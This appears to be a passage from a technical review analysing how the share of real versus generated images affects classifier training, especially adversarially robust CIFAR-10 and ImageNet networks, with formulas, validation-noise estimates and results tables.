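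FID also puts StyleGAN2 ahead of DDPM, although StyleGAN2 images added 2.56 points less robust accuracy. A better guide to the share is how well a classifier does when it trains on each source alone. The parabola peaks at one half when real images alone and generated images alone give the same accuracy, and below one half when the generated images do better. Its peak depends only on the last two columns of the table:

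$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{\text{gain over real only}\,/\,\text{gain over generated only}}}$$

For the PORT team's DDPM images, the curve gives a best share of 0.38, the same as for DeepMind's images, and the team found 0.4. For Hu and colleagues' certified CIFAR-10 networks, it gives 0.36, while the best share they tried was 0.25. The estimates are within about 0.1 of the reported values, which is reasonable for such a simple curve.

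The formula gives 0.74 for BigGAN, so the best share for BigGAN images may be close to that for the blurs, even though the BigGAN images have an FID of 13.78 and the blurs have one of 117.62. By the same reasoning, the best share for the PORT team's StyleGAN images should be a little over one half, despite their good FID, because a network trained on them alone did worse than one trained on real images.

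The formula also makes it less surprising that the best share on CIFAR-10 stayed at 0.3. With a million images, switching from DDPM to EDM raised the best mixture's gain over real images alone from 6.29 to 8.98 points. If accuracy with generated images alone rose by the same amount, and so stayed 2.30 points below the best mixture, the estimated best share would fall only from 0.38 to 0.34. A sweep in steps of about 0.1 would probably miss a change that small.

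The best share of real images also depends on the size of the real dataset, which probably explains why DeepMind made 80% of each ImageNet batch real. A million photographs contain much less sampling noise than CIFAR-10's 50,000, so generated images help less. With the same generator error that makes a real share of 0.3 best on CIFAR-10, the bias-variance model puts the best share for a dataset the size of ImageNet at about 0.9, so a high share on ImageNet is not evidence that the generated images are poor.

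### How flat the peak is

These comparisons would mean more if each best share were precise. The parabola gives an idea of how much a wrong share costs. If the best mixture gains G points over real images alone, then training at a share α instead of α* loses about

$$G\left(\frac{\alpha-\alpha^*}{1-\alpha^*}\right)^2$$

points. With a million EDM images, G is 8.98 and α* is 0.3, so using 0.2 or 0.4 costs about 0.18 points and using 0.5 costs about 0.73. The true peak could be flatter still, because robust overfitting may make training on real images alone unusually bad, which would make the fitted parabola too steep.

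Such small differences are very hard to measure on a validation set of the usual size. DeepMind chose its settings using 1,024 held-out images. At 65% accuracy, the standard error on that many images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65\times 0.35}{1{,}024}} \approx 0.015$$

or 1.5 percentage points. The difference between two networks tested on separate sets of this size would have a standard error of 2.1 points.

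Testing both networks on the same images reduces this uncertainty considerably, because most images are easy or hard for both, and only those that one network gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. The papers do not report how many such images there are, but if they make up 5% of the total, the standard error of the difference is √(0.05/1,024), or about 0.7 points. With 5 million EDM images, a share of 0.2 beats 0.3 by an average of 0.13 points, equivalent to 1.3 of the 1,024 images. If that is the true difference, a share of 0.2 would score higher on the validation set only about 57% of the time, given that standard error.

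A validation set of this size can still rule out a badly wrong share. If one share is 0.73 points worse than another, the better share would score higher on the set about 85% of the time, and almost always if the gap is several points. The set can show that the real share should be well below 0.8 when the diffusion images are good, but it can't show whether 0.2 or 0.3 is better.

Wang and colleagues chose 0.2 using the 10,000 test images instead. With 5% disagreement, the standard error is about 0.22 points. This measures how much the result might change with different test images, whereas their five repeated runs measured how much it changes with a new training run. Choosing the share on the test set can also inflate the final accuracy, though only by about a tenth of a point when the candidates are this close.

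### Pool size

In the 5-million-image comparison, a share of 0.2 did slightly better than 0.3. If 0.3 were still the best share, it should have beaten 0.2 by about 0.2 points. Fitting the parabola to the average difference puts the best share at about 0.21, with a plausible range of roughly 0.12 to 0.27. The range would be wider if the true peak were flatter than the parabola's.

This supports using a share of 0.2 with 5 million images. But it is weak evidence that the best share changed, because a share of 0.25 would fit both pools and only the smaller pool was filtered.

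The bias-variance model also predicts only a small shift above a million generated images. If the best share is 0.30 with a million, the model puts it at 0.28 with 5 million and 0.27 with an unlimited number. It predicts a much larger effect for small pools, with a best share of 0.47 for 100,000 generated images and 0.58 for 50,000. A sweep with such pools would be a much better test of whether sample count matters. It would also take less compute, since it needs few generated images and the differences in robust accuracy between shares should be larger and so easier to detect.

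### Training length and network size

In the three comparisons at 5 million images, a real share of 0.2 had an advantage over 0.3 that shrank from 0.20 to 0.05 points in robust accuracy as training got longer, but grew from 0.08 to 0.28 points in clean accuracy. Longer training might be expected to favour the smaller share because it repeats the real images more. At 1,600 epochs, a share of 0.3 uses each real image 480 times and a share of 0.2 uses it 320 times. Both trends are too small to interpret with confidence, and the batch size increased together with the number of epochs.

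On ImageNet, longer training made generated images less useful. With a ResNet-152 and 80% real images, Gowal and colleagues found that 5 million DDPM images added 2.27 points of robust accuracy after 100 epochs (40.04% to 42.31%) but only 0.86 after 200. On CIFAR-10, longer training helped only when the batches included generated images. This may be because a network takes much longer to overfit a million photographs than 50,000, so the ImageNet network was still improving with longer training on real images alone. If so, the best share on ImageNet may depend on training length, but the team did not test other shares.

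A larger network might need fewer real images because it can fit the generated ones without losing accuracy on photographs. When DeepMind used BigGAN images as the real data, large networks had the greatest advantage over small ones when most of the training images were blurry. The advantage shrank as the share of blurry images fell, until all the networks classified new BigGAN images almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues used the same shares for the WRN-28-10 and the WRN-70-16 in their main recipes. Neither they nor DeepMind reported how the best share changes with network size on real photographs.

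### One real image in eight

The most robust CIFAR-10 network of 2024 was trained with an even smaller share of real images. For the final experiments in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) mixed one CIFAR-10 image with every seven generated ones, a real share of 0.125. They did this to improve the training data's quality, and noted that the 2023 recipe had also mixed in real images. They searched for the best learning rate and batch size for each pool size, but report no search for the best share.

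Their largest network, a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters, reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, about 3 points above the robust accuracy of Wang and colleagues' best network. They trained it on 500 million images, counting repeats, from a pool of 300 million. A third of the pool came from EDM (FID 1.82), a third from EDM with a discriminator that steers it towards realistic images (FID 1.65), and a third from PFGM++, a close relative of diffusion models (FID 1.76).

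Although this recipe lowered the share of real images to 0.125, it gave each real image more weight relative to each generated one. Training used each CIFAR-10 photograph about 1,250 times and each generated image about 1.5 times, a ratio of 857 to 1, compared with 250 to 1 in the best 2023 run. Keeping the 2023 share of 0.2 would have meant using each photograph 2,000 times.

They also trained one network without any real images, using each of the 300 million generated images once. It reached 71.7% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the 2023 network trained with 20% real images, and 93.27% clean accuracy. Real images are evidently not necessary for a very robust classifier. They may still have helped, since the best mixed run was 2 points better, but that run also trained on more images. To measure the effect of the real images, the team would have had to train the same network for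 the same time with and without them.

The team's scaling laws give a rough estimate of that contribution. Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 230 combinations of network and dataset, with 6 million to 316 million parameters and 5 million to 100 million generated images. They fitted the loss under attack with

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. The last term, E, is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and pool. It depends on the quality of the images:

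$$E = 0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

E is 0.56 at an FID of 1.65 and 0.48 for perfect images. The difference corresponds to about 6 points of accuracy under the team's conversion from loss. This is the lasting generator error assumed in the bias-variance model, but here it comes from a curve fitted to real training runs.

Adding real images lowers the FID of the training set as a whole. If an eighth of the images are real, the differences in average features and in their spread both shrink by about an eighth. FID depends roughly on the squares of these differences, so it falls by about a quarter, from 1.65 to 1.26. Under the fitted law, this gives a gain of about 0.8 points with 300 million images (B also depends on FID, which reduces the gain slightly). This gain is plausible, but the law can't identify the best share because it includes no penalty for reusing the same 50,000 photographs.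 The predicted gain therefore always grows with their share.

### Ordinary training with four generators

Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, ran a much broader set of comparisons, training four kinds of classifier on six datasets with images from four generators. They repeated each classifier's training three times. Each generator learned only from the classifier's training images. The classifiers had no adversarial training, so the results concern only clean accuracy.

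Their mixing ratio, which they also write as α, is the number of generated images per real image. A ratio of 1 is a real share of 0.5, and a ratio of 8 is a real share of 0.11. They shuffle the two sets together, so the proportion varies a little from batch to batch. An epoch is one pass through the combined set, so a classifier trained at a ratio of 8 takes nine times as many steps as one trained on real images alone, and each real image is used equally often at every ratio. Lowering the real share here adds generated images and training time, whereas in the adversarial recipes it replaces real images with generated ones.

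The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with images from a DDPM. ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-V2 are convolutional networks, and ViT and Swin-T are transformers.

| Generated images per real image | Real share | Training steps, relative to real only | ResNet-18 | ViT | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 94.85% | 85.44% | 87.67% | 82.52% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 94.51% | 88.82% | 90.56% | 86.32% |
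| 2 | 0.33 | 3 | 94.58% | 90.12% | 91.57% | 87.68% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 5 | 94.43% | 91.96% | 92.54% | 90.37% |
| 8 | 0.11 | 9 | 94.74% | 93.31% | 93.41% | 91.94% |

With the same generator, the best real share is 1 for the ResNet-18 and 0.11 or lower for the other three. None of the four has its best result at an intermediate share. But much of the improvement probably comes from the longer training. In a control with the same number of training steps, Kua and Song added altered copies of real images instead of generated ones, and this produced most of the largest gains.

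They explain the differences between classifiers by how much room each has to improve. Adding generated images cannot reduce a classifier's error below the lowest error possible for that type of classifier, and the ResNet-18 had little to gain because its accuracy was already 94.85%. This may also explain why generated images help so much in adversarial training, where a WRN-28-10 trained on real images alone has a robust accuracy of only about 54%. Generated images could improve a robust classifier a lot even if they do nothing for an ordinary classifier that is already accurate.

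They also derive an upper limit on the error of a classifier trained on a mixture. Written in terms of the real share α, with losses between 0 and 1, its two main terms are

$$2(1-\alpha)\,d \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{\alpha\,\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here d is the total variation distance between the real and generated distributions, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. The number of real images is n, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Reducing α increases the first term and reduces the second.

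These two terms can't produce an intermediate best share, even though they seem to describe the trade-off behind one. The first is linear in α and the second is a square root, so their sum is always lowest with either all real images or none. With 45,000 real images and δ = 0.05, generated images lower the sum only if d is below about 0.004, but Kua and Song estimate that d is at least 0.03 for the best of the four CIFAR-10 generators. The two terms therefore favour using only real images, although three of the four classifiers gained 5.7 to 9.4 points from DDPM images. The full limit has other terms, which the paper does not estimate, and the authors use it only to interpret trends.

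They estimate d by measuring each classifier's error on the real test set and on about 5,000 new generated images, then taking the largest difference across 36 classifiers. On CIFAR-10, d is 0.77 for a variational autoencoder with an FID of 113.9, and between 0.03 and 0.10 for the three better generators. At a real share of 0.5, the autoencoder's images lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by 1.47 points and left the other classifiers' accuracy almost unchanged. Images from the better generators lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by at most 0.54 points and raised that of the other classifiers. This agrees with the broad pattern in adversarial training, where very poor images need a much larger real share.

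The better generators are harder to rank. VP-SDE, a diffusion model with a different noise process, had a lower FID than the DDPM on CIFAR-10 (6.7 against 11.0) and a lower estimate of d. Yet at a real share of 0.11, the ViT, the Swin-T and the ResNet-18 were slightly more accurate with the DDPM images, and the ConvNeXt-V2 did equally well with both. These differences could be due to chance, since they were at most 0.58 points and the team trained each generator only once per dataset.

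The same generated images can raise one classifier's accuracy and lower another's. On DermaMNIST, which has about 6,300 training images of skin lesions, VP-SDE images at a real share of 0.11 raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 78.35% to 82.83% but lowered the ViT's from 77.64% to 75.66%. Two thirds of the real images belong to one class, while the generated set has equal numbers of every class, so some of the effect may come from the change in class proportions.

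Kua and Song also varied the amount of real data, retraining the generator each time on the remaining photographs. These are the CIFAR-10 results at a real share of 0.5.

| Real images | ResNet-18, real only | ResNet-18, with VP-SDE images | ResNet-18, with altered copies | ConvNeXt-V2, real only | ConvNeXt-V2, with VP-SDE images | ConvNeXt-V2, with altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 84.20% | 86.26% | 87.25% | 61.04% | 71.01% | 66.85% |
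| 18,000 | 90.24% | 90.90% | 91.35% | 71.04% | 78.81% | 75.08% |
| 27,000 | 92.50% | 92.61% | 93.36% | 75.66% | 82.69% | 79.73% |
| 36,000 | 93.76% | 93.54% | 94.24% | 79.39% | 84.59% | 84.02% |
| 45,000 | 94.85% | 94.44% | 95.11% | 82.52% | 86.76% | 85.77% |

Generated images helped both classifiers most when real images were scarce, even though the generator was worse. The estimate of d for VP-SDE was 0.13 with 9,000 real images and 0.03 with 45,000. As the real dataset grew, the effect of generated images on the ResNet-18 went from a gain of 2.06 points to a loss of 0.41. At every dataset size, altered copies did better than generated images for the ResNet-18 but worse for the ConvNeXt-V2.

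This suggests that the best real share rises with the number of real images, as does DeepMind's choice of 0.8 for ImageNet. However, the published figures for the smaller datasets cover only a real share of 0.5, so they do not show the best share at each size.
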